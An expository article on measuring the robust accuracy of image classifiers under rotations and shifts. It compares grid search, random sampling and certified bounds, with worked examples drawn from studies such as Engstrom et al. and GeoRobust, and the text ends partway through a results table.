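# Grid search, random sampling and certified bounds as measures of robust accuracy

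## What robust accuracy means and the three ways to measure it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change in a stated set, such as all rotations of an image up to 30 degrees or all sideways shifts up to three pixels. Ordinary accuracy, also known as clean accuracy, is measured only on unaltered inputs, and the two numbers can differ greatly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a standard neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 92.6% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. For each photograph, they then searched for a combination of a rotation of at most 30 degrees and a shift of at most 3 pixels that would produce a wrong answer. They found one for all but 2.8% of the photographs.

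Strictly, 2.8% is an upper limit on the robust accuracy, because Engstrom and colleagues tried only 31 of the infinitely many angles between −30 and 30 degrees. They used a grid search, which tests evenly spaced members of the set. Random sampling tests members picked by chance, and a certified bound comes from a mathematical proof that covers every member. Grid searches and random samples tend to overestimate robust accuracy, certified bounds tend to underestimate it, and in most cases researchers can only bracket the true value between them.

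### Definitions, with a rotated image as the running case

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score per class; its prediction is the class with the highest score. The correct class of $x$ is $y$. The perturbation set contains every changed version of $x$ that a robustness claim covers. For rotation, it contains the images $T(x,\theta)$, where $T$ is the rotation procedure and the angle $\theta$ runs from −30° to 30°. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes changes of brightness, contrast, blur and scale in the same form, as a fixed function of an image and a parameter, so an attacker can choose only the parameter.

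To compute a rotated image, software goes through the pixel positions of the new image and works out where in the old image each value comes from. With the centre of the image as origin, the value at position $(i,j)$ comes from

$$(i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta,\; -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta),$$

and this point seldom falls exactly on a pixel. Bilinear interpolation therefore takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Each pixel's weight shrinks in proportion to its horizontal and its vertical distance from the point.

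Some pixels in a transformed picture, such as the corners after a rotation, correspond to points outside the original frame. Padding is the rule that assigns values to these points. Black padding sets them to zero, while reflection padding mirrors the picture at its edge.

Both rules belong to the perturbation set, although reports often give only the range of angles. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) certified CIFAR-10 images against a camera that turns sideways by up to 2.5 degrees. They could certify 34% of the images with black padding and 42% with reflection padding. Engstrom and colleagues also saw a significant drop in accuracy when they trained with one kind of padding and tested with the other.

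The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x,\theta) = f_y(T(x,\theta)) - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(T(x,\theta)).$$

It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which the definition below counts as a failure.) An image is robust if $m(x,\theta) > 0$ for every angle in the range, and true robust accuracy is

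$$\frac{\text{number of test images with } m(x,\theta)>0 \text{ for every } \theta \text{ in the range}}{\text{number of test images}}.$$

Since the range includes $\theta = 0$, a robust image must be classified correctly when unrotated, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A single misclassified angle disqualifies an image, which makes the measure much stricter than an average over angles. The CIFAR-10 network above scored 75.4% when each photograph received one random rotation, and 24.7% when a photograph counted only if the network classified it correctly at all 31 rotations on the grid.

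### What a search can miss

To test rotation and shift together, Engstrom and colleagues combined 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 775 altered copies of each image. Their random version, worst-of-$k$, draws $k$ combinations at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst. For both searches, the search figure is the share of test images for which the classifier gets every copy tested right.

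A search tests finitely many members of the perturbation set. Any failure it finds is real, since anyone can rerun the classifier on that altered image and see the error. If it finds none, it has shown only that the classifier is correct on the members it tried. A search can therefore count a non-robust image as robust, but never the reverse. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) makes the same point about verification. If one treats "nothing found" as "robust", any heuristic search becomes a verification method that accepts every robust input, along with some that are not robust.

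How much the figure overestimates robust accuracy depends on the search. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 60.9% against one random combination of rotation and shift, 20.1% against the worst of ten, and 2.8% against the grid. All three are valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states the general rule for pixel noise, that stronger attacks cause more misclassifications and so tighten the upper bound.

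Robust accuracy measured by search can even exceed clean accuracy. One network in the Engstrom study, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, correctly classified 66.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and 68.6% of randomly transformed ones. Random sampling almost never selects the unaltered image, so a photograph that the network misclassifies when unaltered can still count as correct. Including the unaltered image in every search prevents this.

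### What a certificate can miss

A verifier is a program that tries to prove an image robust. It usually computes a number $L(x)$ that lies at or below the margin at every angle in the range. If $L(x)$ is positive, so is every margin, and the image is certified. The certified figure is the share of test images that the verifier certifies.

Certified bounds err in the other direction, because a positive $L(x)$ is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Suppose the margin never drops below 0.3, but the verifier can only show that it stays above −0.1. The image is robust, but the verifier can't prove it. Such loose bounds arise when the verifier works on a simplified problem. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain that the exact set of images that a range of rotations can produce is intractable to compute. They enclose it in a larger set, called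 a relaxation, using straight-line limits on how each pixel varies with the angle. The proof then has to hold for every image in the larger set, including images that no rotation of the original would produce.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an image robust when it is not. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, includes this in its definition by requiring the answer "not verified" whenever the perturbation set contains a failure. It also allows probabilistic verifiers, which may break this rule with a small, fixed probability. A sound verifier is also complete if, given enough time, it decides every case, so that "not verified" means a failure exists. Complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice limits it to small networks. Most verifiers are therefore incomplete. When an incomplete verifier returns no proof, either the image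 is not robust or the bound was too loose.

### The ordering of the three figures

Take a test set of $n$ images. Let $C$ be the images with a certificate, $R$ the images that are truly robust, and $S$ the images that survive the search. A sound certificate exists only for robust images, so every member of $C$ is in $R$. A robust image has no failure for a search to find, so every member of $R$ is in $S$. Counting the members and dividing by $n$ gives

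$$\frac{|C|}{n} \;\le\; \frac{|R|}{n} \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{n},$$

or in words: certified figure ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ search figure. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, arrive at the same bracket by sorting inputs into true and false positives and negatives. With a sound verifier the false positives are an empty set, and the false negatives, robust inputs without a proof, are what holds the certified figure down.

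Researchers sometimes use the ordering to test their own certificates. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that accuracy under a strong attack exceeded certified accuracy at every size of perturbation, and presents this as an indication that the certification is correct. This check is fairly weak because the argument above applies to each image separately, and the totals can fall in the right order even if the attack broke some certified images.

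The derivation also assumes rather a lot about how the two figures came about:

- Both must concern the same classifier. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies by majority vote over many randomly perturbed copies of the input, and its certificate covers the vote. A search against the underlying network measures something else.
- The perturbation set must be the same, down to interpolation and padding.
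- So must the test images, including the denominator. Cohen and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier verifier, PWL, which certified 91 images out of 100. The network got only 98 of the 100 right to begin with, so the same result also appears as 92.9%.
- "Correct" must mean the same thing. The certification goal of Li and colleagues in *TSS* is that the prediction does not change. A cat that the classifier labels "dog" at every angle meets that goal, and it adds nothing to robust accuracy.
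- Outputs must be repeatable. As Szász and colleagues point out, proofs concern the network in exact arithmetic, while the outputs of a deployed network can vary with the order in which the hardware adds up its numbers.
- The certificate must be sound. With randomized smoothing this holds only up to a stated probability, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) accordingly treats the certified accuracy of a test set as a quantity to estimate, with a lower bound that holds at a chosen level of confidence.

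If one of these conditions fails, the certified figure can end up above the search figure.

### An example with 100 images

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 unrotated test images right. A grid search over rotations up to 30 degrees finds no failure for 66 of the images, and a sound verifier certifies 58. All six conditions hold.

| Images | Unrotated | Grid search | Verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
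| 20 | wrong | failure at 0° | no proof | not robust |
| 14 | correct | failure at another angle | no proof | not robust |
| 8 | correct | no failure | no proof | undecided |
| 58 | correct | no failure | proof | robust |

The grid search found failures on 34 of the 100 images, and the verifier proved 58 robust. The remaining 8 are undecided inputs. Each may fail at an angle between two grid angles, or it may be robust but the bound is too loose to prove it. True robust accuracy on this test set is therefore from 58% to 66%.

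The midpoint of the two bounds, 62%, would be the robust accuracy only if exactly four of the eight undecided images were robust, and neither method provides evidence that this is likelier than none or all eight. The midpoint also depends on the verifier. If a better verifier certified 65 images for the same network, the midpoint would rise to 65.5%.

Maleki and Adibi's results include a real case of this. They took a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 10% of the inputs, so the search figure is 90%. A verifier with a linear relaxation certified 42%, and a slower one with a tighter, semidefinite relaxation certified 88%. The midpoint between the search and certified figures is 66% with the linear verifier and 89% with the semidefinite one. True robust accuracy must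 lie between 88% and 90%, so the first midpoint is at least 22 percentage points too low.

Sometimes the lower and upper bounds are equal. For a second MNIST network, Maleki and Adibi report 88% certified accuracy and a 12% attack success rate, so both bounds are 88%. Clean accuracy can also serve as the upper bound. One of the MNIST networks that Cohen and colleagues tested classified 98 of 100 unrotated digits correctly, and they certified all 98 for rotations up to 30 degrees, so a search within that range would have found no errors on those digits.

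The bracket applies only to these 100 images, so it is not a confidence interval. Estimates for new images from the same source also have sampling error. With a share near 60% and 100 images, the standard error is about five percentage points.

### Why a grid works for rotation and not for pixel noise

The number of points on a grid is the product of the number of values for each parameter. With one angle and two shifts, this gave 775 copies per image, which a computer can check quickly. Pixel noise has a separate parameter for every pixel and colour channel. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 parameters, so a grid with just two values for each would have $2^{784}$ points, about $10^{236}$. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 parameters, the same kind of grid would have about $10^{925}$ points.

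Searches for harmful pixel noise therefore follow the gradient, repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The accuracy they measure depends on which attacks someone chose to run. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts this with certified accuracy, which is a floor whatever the attacker does. Gradient search does badly on rotations and shifts, even though they involve only three parameters. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps in the space of angles and shifts left accuracy at 62.7%, slightly higher than a single random draw did, while grid search reduced it to 2.8%. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the error as a function of angle and shift, which has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck.

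A grid's advantage shrinks well before the number of dimensions reaches the thousands. Durand and colleagues study changes in camera pose, which has six degrees of freedom. A grid with 31 values for each would need about 888 million copies of every image. Even for a single angle, a grid only samples a continuous range and leaves the angles between grid points untested.

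## How grid spacing decides which failures are found

A classifier may get a photograph right at 10 and 12 degrees but wrong at 11. A grid that tests only even angles counts this photograph as robust. How often this happens depends on the grid spacing and on the width and location of the failures. A grid search can prove robustness if one knows how fast the margin can change between grid points.

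### The algorithm and its cost

For each image, a grid search runs the classifier at every combination of evenly spaced parameter values and records the margin. The image fails if any recorded margin is zero or negative. A program that computes only the search figure can stop at each image's first failure. Robust images therefore take the most computation, because the program must check the whole grid.

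A range of width $W$ with spacing $s$ has $W/s + 1$ values if the grid includes both ends. With $k$ values for each of $n$ parameters, the grid has $k^n$ points, so the computation grows exponentially with $n$. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) allows six parameters: two shifts, a rotation, a shear (slanting the image) and separate horizontal and vertical scaling. Ten values for each would give a million copies of every image. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a time of about 251 seconds per image on a graphics card for a grid of 100,000 copies. At that rate, a million copies would take 42 minutes, and a test set of 10,000 images would take more than nine months. Barbany Mayor used grid search to test finished models but not to train them, because it needs so many runs of the network even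 with few parameters.

### When a finer grid gives a higher figure

Halving the spacing of a grid keeps every old point and adds a new one between each pair of neighbours, so the new grid finds every failure that the old one found, and perhaps more. Mathematicians call this kind of refinement nested. If grid $G$ is contained in grid $G'$, the search figure for $G'$ is at most the figure for $G$.

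This doesn't hold for a finer grid that leaves out some of the old points. Over the range from −30° to 30°, a grid with 10° spacing tests seven angles, including 10°. A grid with 6° spacing tests eleven, including 6° and 12° but not 10°. Suppose that three of 100 test images fail only between 9.5° and 10.5°, one fails only between 11.5° and 12.5°, and the rest are robust. The coarse grid finds three failures and gives a robust accuracy of 97%, while the finer grid finds only one and gives 99%.

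Both figures are higher than the true figure of 96%. Someone who has already run both grids can get a better estimate by counting an image as a survivor only if it survived both, which here gives 96%.

### The chance of missing a narrow failure

Suppose now that the classifier fails on an image in a single band of angles 0.5° wide. The grid has 2° spacing, and the experimenter shifts it as a whole by a random offset between 0° and 2°. As the offset runs through its range, the grid points sweep over every angle exactly once. Some grid point lies inside the band for $0.5/2$ of the offsets, so the search finds the failure with probability 0.25 and misses it with probability 0.75. For a band of width $w$ and spacing $s$,

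$$P(\text{miss}) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{w}{s}\right).$$

A band at least as wide as the spacing always contains a grid point. With 2° spacing, a search can therefore miss only bands narrower than 2°.

| Spacing | Angles tested in a 60° range | Chance of missing a 0.5° band |
|---|---|---|
| 4° | 15 | 87.5% |
| 2° | 30 | 75% |
| 1° | 60 | 50% |
| 0.5° | 120 | 0% |

If 12 of 100 images each fail in only one such band, the grid with 2° spacing misses nine of these failures on average, so the robust accuracy measured by grid search is nine percentage points too high.

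In practice most grids have no random offset, so a grid that starts at −30° either hits a given band every time it is run or always misses it. The 75% still describes the risk if the band is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid points, which is an assumption about the classifier. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence on where failures lie, from tests of an image classifier on every level of two transformations. Blurring an image beyond a certain strength always caused an error, so even a coarse grid would have found it if it reached the strongest blur. Changes in brightness caused errors at scattered levels with no obvious pattern, as did most of the other transformations in the paper. The assumption is probably too optimistic for a network trained on the same grid angles that are later used to test it, because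 training corrects errors at exactly those angles.

Having several failure bands can make an image easier to catch, depending on how far apart the bands are. Take two bands, each 0.5° wide, and a grid with 2° spacing. If the bands are 1° apart, no offset hits both, and the chance of missing both falls to 50%. If they are 2° apart, every offset that misses one also misses the other, so the second band doesn't help.

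### Three parameters at once

With more parameters, the chances of a hit multiply. Let the perturbation set contain rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the ranges that both Engstrom and colleagues and Barbany Mayor use. This set is a box of 60° by 6 pixels by 6 pixels. Suppose that the classifier fails only inside a smaller box of 0.5° by 0.5 by 0.5 pixels. The 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues has a spacing of 2° and 1.5 pixels. With a random offset, a grid with this spacing hits the small box with probability

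$$\frac{0.5}{2} \times \frac{0.5}{1.5} \times \frac{0.5}{1.5} = \frac{1}{36},$$

and misses it about 97% of the time.

To be sure of a hit, the spacing has to be at most 0.5 in every parameter. A grid with that spacing that includes the ends of each range has

$$121 \times 13 \times 13 = 20{,}449$$

points, about 26 times as many as the original grid. To be sure of hitting a box with sides half as long, the grid needs 241 × 25 × 25 = 150,625 points. Adding Barbany Mayor's other three parameters to the first of these grids, with shear in steps of 0.5° from −20° to 20° and both scaling factors in steps of 0.05 from 0.6 to 1.4, brings it to about 479 million points.

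These guarantees require that the whole small box lies inside the failure region, so a grid can miss a region that is long but thin. Suppose the classifier fails whenever the horizontal shift exceeds the vertical shift by 0.4 to 0.6 pixels. These failures form a diagonal strip across almost the entire range of shifts. A grid of whole-pixel shifts contains no point of the strip, because the difference between two whole numbers is always a whole number.

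### How a slope limit turns a grid into a proof

The classifier could fail in a narrow band only if its margin dropped steeply enough to get below zero and back between two grid points. A Lipschitz constant rules out drops that are too steep. For a single angle, it is a number $L$ such that

$$|m(x,\theta) - m(x,\theta')| \le L\,|\theta - \theta'|$$

for every pair of angles in the range. If the grid has spacing $s$ and includes both ends of the range, no angle is further than $s/2$ from a grid angle. The margin can fall by at most $L \cdot s/2$ over that distance, so at every angle

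$$m(x,\theta) \;\ge\; m_{\text{grid}} - \frac{L s}{2},$$

where $m_{\text{grid}}$ is the lowest margin on the grid. If the right-hand side is positive, the image is robust.

Suppose the lowest margin on the grid is 0.3 and $L$ is 0.2 per degree. With 2° spacing, every angle is within 1° of a grid point, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 everywhere, which proves the image is robust. With 4° spacing and the same lowest margin, the bound is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the image may be robust but the grid doesn't prove it. Any spacing below 3° would be enough to prove robustness here.

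Considering neighbouring pairs of grid angles can give a tighter bound from the same grid. Between two neighbouring angles with margins $a$ and $b$, the margin cannot fall below $(a+b)/2 - Ls/2$, because it has to fall from one value and rise to the other within the same slope limit. If both neighbours of the angle with margin 0.3 in the 4° grid had margins of 0.7, the bound between that angle and each neighbour would be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The coarser grid would then also give a proof, provided that the bounds for all other pairs were positive too.

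With several parameters, each one contributes its own correction, and the bound becomes $m_{\text{grid}} - \tfrac12(L_1 s_1 + \dots + L_n s_n)$. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, derive the same kind of condition for changes to individual pixels. They require that at every grid point

$$d \;\le\; \frac{2g}{\hbar_y + \hbar_j}$$

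for every other class $j$. Here $d$ is the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell, $g$ is the margin at that point, and $\hbar_y$ and $\hbar_j$ are Lipschitz constants for the scores of the predicted class and of class $j$. The two constants add up because the margin is a difference of two scores, and one can fall while the other rises. In Euclidean distance, the corners of a cell over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit lie 28 times the spacing apart, since $\sqrt{784} = 28$. The spacing must shrink accordingly, and the grid was already far too large to run.

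Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, avoid some of this computation by changing only one, two or three pixels at a time. They prove that the lowest value on the grid differs from the true minimum by at most the Lipschitz constant times half a cell's diagonal. With ten values per pixel, checking each pixel of a digit on its own takes 7,840 runs of the network. Checking every pair takes about 31 million, because there are 306,936 pairs, each with a grid of 100 points.

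All of this depends on a valid $L$. Wang and colleagues prove that one exists for the transformation step. With bilinear interpolation, a pixel's value changes at a limited rate as its source point moves, and the source point moves at a limited rate as the angle changes. If the network also has a Lipschitz constant, so does the transformation followed by the network. But computing the smallest valid constant of a network is NP-hard. An easy substitute is the product of the layers' constants, which *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) describes as rather loose and overly pessimistic.

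Overestimating the constant $L$ keeps the proof valid but requires more grid points. If the best available $L$ in the example were 2 per degree instead of 0.2, the spacing would have to be below 0.3°, and the grid would need over 200 angles instead of just over 20. For three parameters, a tenfold overestimate in each makes the grid about a thousand times larger. Underestimating $L$ allows a coarser grid but makes the proof invalid.

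### Testing every image that a rotation can produce

Pei and colleagues found a way to do without a Lipschitz constant when the software uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives each pixel of the rotated image the value of the closest pixel in the original. To find that pixel, the software rounds the source coordinates to whole numbers. A tiny change of angle usually leaves all the rounded coordinates unchanged, so the rotated image stays exactly the same.

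Their program, VeriVis, computes the angles at which the rotated image changes. During a rotation, each pixel's coordinates move along a circle around the centre of the image. The rounded position changes only when the coordinates cross a line halfway between two rows or two columns of pixels. VeriVis finds the angles of these crossings for every pixel and sorts them into one list. Pei and colleagues call these angles critical parameter values. The image doesn't change between two neighbouring angles on the list, so one test covers the whole interval.

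For an image of $N$ pixels, the number of critical angles grows at most in proportion to $N^2$. A 224 × 224 image has up to 95,496 of them between −2° and 2°, and a 299 × 299 image has up to 225,552. A grid with 2° spacing would test three angles in the same range. Testing all the critical angles for one image took about 12 minutes with VGG-19, a large image classifier. No angle then remains untested, and the search figure equals true robust accuracy if VeriVis checks for the correct class. Pei and colleagues checked only whether the prediction changed. The method needs no access to the network's internals, and Pei and colleagues also used it on commercial image-recognition services, with transformations that need less computation than rotation.

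VeriVis tests combined transformations by trying every combination of their critical values. It counts 400 critical values for shifts of up to 10 pixels, so combining these shifts with the rotations above would require about 38 million tests for one 224 × 224 image. At the speed reported for VGG-19, this would take more than three days.

Enumeration breaks down with bilinear interpolation, which Cohen and colleagues call the most common choice in this field. Take a source point that moves from a black pixel with value 0 to a white neighbour with value 1. Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives 0 until the point is halfway and 1 afterwards, so there are two possible values. Bilinear interpolation gives 0.37 when the point has covered 37% of the distance, and 0.371 slightly later. In the notation of *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020), the value between four neighbouring pixels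 is

$$A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,$$

where $v$ and $w$ are the coordinates of the source point and the other letters depend on the four pixel values. It varies continuously with the angle, so there are infinitely many different images between two critical angles. A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so the list of possible images is finite in a literal sense. It is much longer, though, and where one image gives way to the next depends on the colours in the picture as well as on its size.

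Each kind of interpolation therefore allows only one of the two methods of proof. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the images can be listed, but pixels jump from one value to another, so the margin can jump too and in general has no Lipschitz constant. With bilinear interpolation, the margin has a Lipschitz constant, but there are too many images to list.

### Adaptive search with the DIRECT algorithm

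An ordinary grid tests angles where the margin is high as densely as angles where the classifier almost fails. An adaptive search uses the margins it has already measured to decide where to test next. Wang and colleagues built their program GeoRobust on one such method, DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), which searches for the lowest margin in a box of parameters. *Adaptive Block Coordinate DIRECT algorithm* (2016) explains that DIRECT grew out of older methods by Piyavskii and Shubert. Unlike those methods, DIRECT doesn't need to know the Lipschitz constant.

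With a single angle between −30° and 30°, DIRECT first measures the margin at the midpoint, 0°. It then cuts the range into three equal intervals and measures the margin at the two new midpoints, −20° and 20°. Cutting into three keeps the old midpoint in the middle of its new interval, so no test goes to waste. (With a cut into two halves, it would end up on the border between them.) Suppose that the margins are 0.8 at −20°, 0.9 at 0° and 0.5 at 20°. The third is the lowest, so DIRECT splits the interval around 20° next and gets this picture:

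| Interval | Midpoint | Half-width | Margin at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° to −10° | −20° | 10° | 0.8 |
| −10° to 10° | 0° | 10° | 0.9 |
| 10° to 16.7° | 13.3° | 3.3° | 0.6 |
| 16.7° to 23.3° | 20° | 3.3° | 0.5 |
| 23.3° to 30° | 26.7° | 3.3° | 0.3 |

An interval can contain a very low margin because its midpoint is already low or because it is wide and leaves room for a drop. How much weight the width deserves depends on the unknown Lipschitz constant. DIRECT gets around this by considering every possible constant $K$ at once. It selects an interval if, for at least one positive $K$, the interval has the lowest value of

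$$m(\text{midpoint}) - K \times \text{half-width}.$$

Such an interval is called potentially optimal. In the example, the interval from 23.3° to 30° has the lowest value for every $K$ below 0.075 per degree, and the interval from −30° to −10° has the lowest value for every larger $K$. DIRECT splits both, so it samples more closely around the worst angle found so far and also in a part of the range that it has hardly tested. A second condition excludes intervals that could improve on the current minimum only by a negligible amount, because otherwise the search could keep splitting tiny intervals around one point.

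With several parameters, the intervals become boxes. DIRECT cuts a box only along its longest sides, and *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) points out that this ensures boxes eventually shrink in every dimension. The first split of a three-parameter cube takes six new measurements and leaves seven boxes. GeoRobust arranges the cuts so that the lowest new margin ends up in one of the largest boxes, which makes that box more likely to be split again soon.

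GeoRobust also selects more boxes per round than DIRECT, which picks only the best box of each size to limit the number of measurements. A graphics card can run a network on a batch of images in little more time than on one, so GeoRobust takes up to $\alpha$ boxes of each size. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ in most of their tests.

### What the depth cap and the convergence theorem guarantee

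GeoRobust stops after a set number of rounds or measurements, and it never cuts any side of a box more than $D$ times. Each cut divides a side by three, so the smallest possible boxes have sides $3^{-D}$ times the full range. With $n$ parameters, there are at most $3^{nD}$ of these boxes, which is also the most measurements GeoRobust can make. If it makes them all, it has done an ordinary grid search.

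In Wang and colleagues' one-parameter tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust searched more or less the full grid. They set $D = 5$, which gives a grid of $3^5 = 243$ points, and report an average of 244 measurements per image. For rotations up to 30 degrees either way, the grid spacing is 60°/243, or about 0.25°. A search this fine finds every failure band at least 0.25° wide, and misses a 0.1° band with a probability of about 60% if the band is equally likely to lie anywhere. With rotation, scaling and two shifts, $D$ was 6 and the full grid would have had $3^{24}$ points, about 282 billion, but GeoRobust made only about 1,300 measurements per image.

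DIRECT does find the lowest margin eventually. In every round, at least one of the largest remaining boxes qualifies for splitting, because a large enough $K$ always favours size. No box can stay large forever, and the measured points come arbitrarily close to every point of the range. Wang and colleagues put a rate on this. If $K$ is now the true Lipschitz constant, with each parameter range rescaled to length 1, then after $T$ rounds

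$$\text{lowest margin found} - \text{true lowest margin} \;<\; K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

The proof gives the maximum number of rounds it can take until no box of a given size is left. The true minimum lies in one of the boxes, and if that box is small, the margin at its centre can't be much higher than the minimum.

For a slope of 0.2 per degree over a 60° range, $K$ is 12. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 then takes about 120 rounds with one parameter and, for the same $K$, about 207 million with four. After the 150 rounds that Wang and colleagues allowed for four parameters, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is below about 3.4. If the scores are probabilities, the margin always lies between −1 and 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The theorem also assumes that splitting can continue indefinitely, which the depth cap prevents.

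DIRECT usually does better than this worst case, but it can still be slow. *Global Search Based on Efficient Diagonal Partitions* (2011) gives two reasons: DIRECT may take many measurements in small boxes around a low point that isn't the lowest, and it assesses each box only by the measurement at its centre, without using information from neighbouring boxes.

### Why GeoRobust's lower bound is an estimate

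Up to this point GeoRobust is a search, and the lowest margin it finds gives an upper bound on the true minimum. Wang and colleagues also want a lower bound that is available whenever the program stops, so that they can declare an image verified if the bound is positive. They compute it as

$$m^* = m(c_o) - \hat K\,\bar\sigma_o,$$

where $c_o$ is the centre of the box with the lowest margin so far and $\bar\sigma_o$ is half the sum of that box's side lengths. $\hat K$ is the steepest slope that the program has seen between a box's centre and the new points around it.

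This has the same form as the Lipschitz correction of a grid, with $\hat K$ in place of $L$. No observed slope can be steeper than the steepest one that exists, so $\hat K$ is at most the smallest valid Lipschitz constant and may be smaller. The correction is only guaranteed to be safe if the constant is at least as large as the smallest valid one. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* makes the more general point that lower bounds and heuristic estimates of a Lipschitz constant can indicate how robust a network is but cannot certify its robustness.

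The formula also ignores all boxes except the best one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, writing that $m^*$ is a lower bound as long as the chosen box contains the global minimum. Even then, the bound is valid only if $\hat K$ is large enough for that box. The program cannot check whether the box contains the global minimum without already knowing that minimum.

Both problems show up in the five-interval example. The steepest slope so far is between 20° and 26.7°, where the margin fell from 0.5 to 0.3, or 0.03 per degree. The best interval has a half-width of 3.3°, so

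$$m^* = 0.3 - 0.03 \times 3.3 = 0.2.$$

If the program stopped here, it would declare the image verified. Suppose, however, that the classifier fails between −6° and −5.5°, where the margin dips to −0.05. The margin at 0° is 0.9, so the dip requires an average slope of about 0.17 per degree, which is below a true Lipschitz constant of 0.2. None of the five measurements was close enough to detect it. A valid bound would use the true constant and take the lowest value over all five intervals, which is 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. A negative bound cannot verify the image, and no better bound is available with only five measurements.

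Three more splits in that region would bring a measurement to −5.9° and reveal this failure. With $D = 5$ and a single angle, GeoRobust measures densely enough for its estimate to be fairly trustworthy, though still not proven. With four parameters and about 1,300 measurements, the measurements are much sparser, so a failure can more easily lie far from all of them. The accuracy that Wang and colleagues call verified is therefore not certified by a sound verifier. It can be higher than true robust accuracy when the program misses a steep drop, and lower when the correction term is larger than necessary.

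The same kind of search gives a proof only if an upper limit on the slope is established beforehand and applied to every box. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) does this for a simpler problem than bounding the margin of a whole network. It bounds individual pixel values as functions of the transformation parameters, for which it can compute a valid Lipschitz constant, and splits the parameter range until the bounds are tight enough.

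## What a random search without failures shows

Worst-of-$k$, the random search of Engstrom and colleagues, draws $k$ combinations of parameters independently and uniformly from those allowed. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a grid spacing and can add draws at any time. Because the earlier draws stay in the sample, adding more can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

### The chance of missing every failure

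Suppose the classifier fails on a share $p$ of the perturbation set. One draw avoids the failures with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent draws all avoid them with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^k.$$

A failure band 0.5° wide makes up 1/120 of a 60° range. A search with 31 random angles misses it with probability $(119/120)^{31}$, or 77%. To have a 95% chance of hitting the band, the search needs 358 angles.

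A grid with 2° spacing has about 31 points in the same range. With a random offset, it compares with 31 random angles as follows:

| Width of the failure band | Share of the range | Random search misses | Grid misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.8% | 77% | 75% |
| 1° | 1.7% | 59% | 50% |
| 2° | 3.3% | 35% | 0% |
| 4° | 6.7% | 12% | 0% |

The two searches do about equally well on the narrowest band, but random search still misses wide bands that the grid always hits, because random angles cluster and leave gaps. If 31 random angles cut a 60° range into 32 pieces, the longest piece averages 7.6°.

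The shape and position of the failures don't affect a random search's chance of finding one. A grid of whole-pixel shifts always misses the diagonal strip of failures, which makes up 3.1% of all shifts up to 3 pixels. A search with 49 random draws, as many as the grid has points, hits the strip 78% of the time.

With three parameters, the small failure box of 0.5° by 0.5 pixels by 0.5 pixels is 1/17,280 of the perturbation set. A random search needs about 52,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it, while a grid of 20,449 points is certain to hit it.

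### How the searches compared on real networks

Engstrom and colleagues ran random, gradient-based and grid searches against the same networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Rotations again went up to 30 degrees, and shifts up to 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for the larger ImageNet photographs. They used the same 775-point grid for all three datasets, so neighbouring shifts on ImageNet were 12 pixels apart.

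The gradient search started from a random combination of angle and shifts, and each of its 200 steps covered 1% of the parameter range. The table gives accuracy under each search for networks with standard training and for networks trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

| Network | Unaltered | One random draw | Worst of 10 | Gradient | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
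| MNIST, random transformations | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
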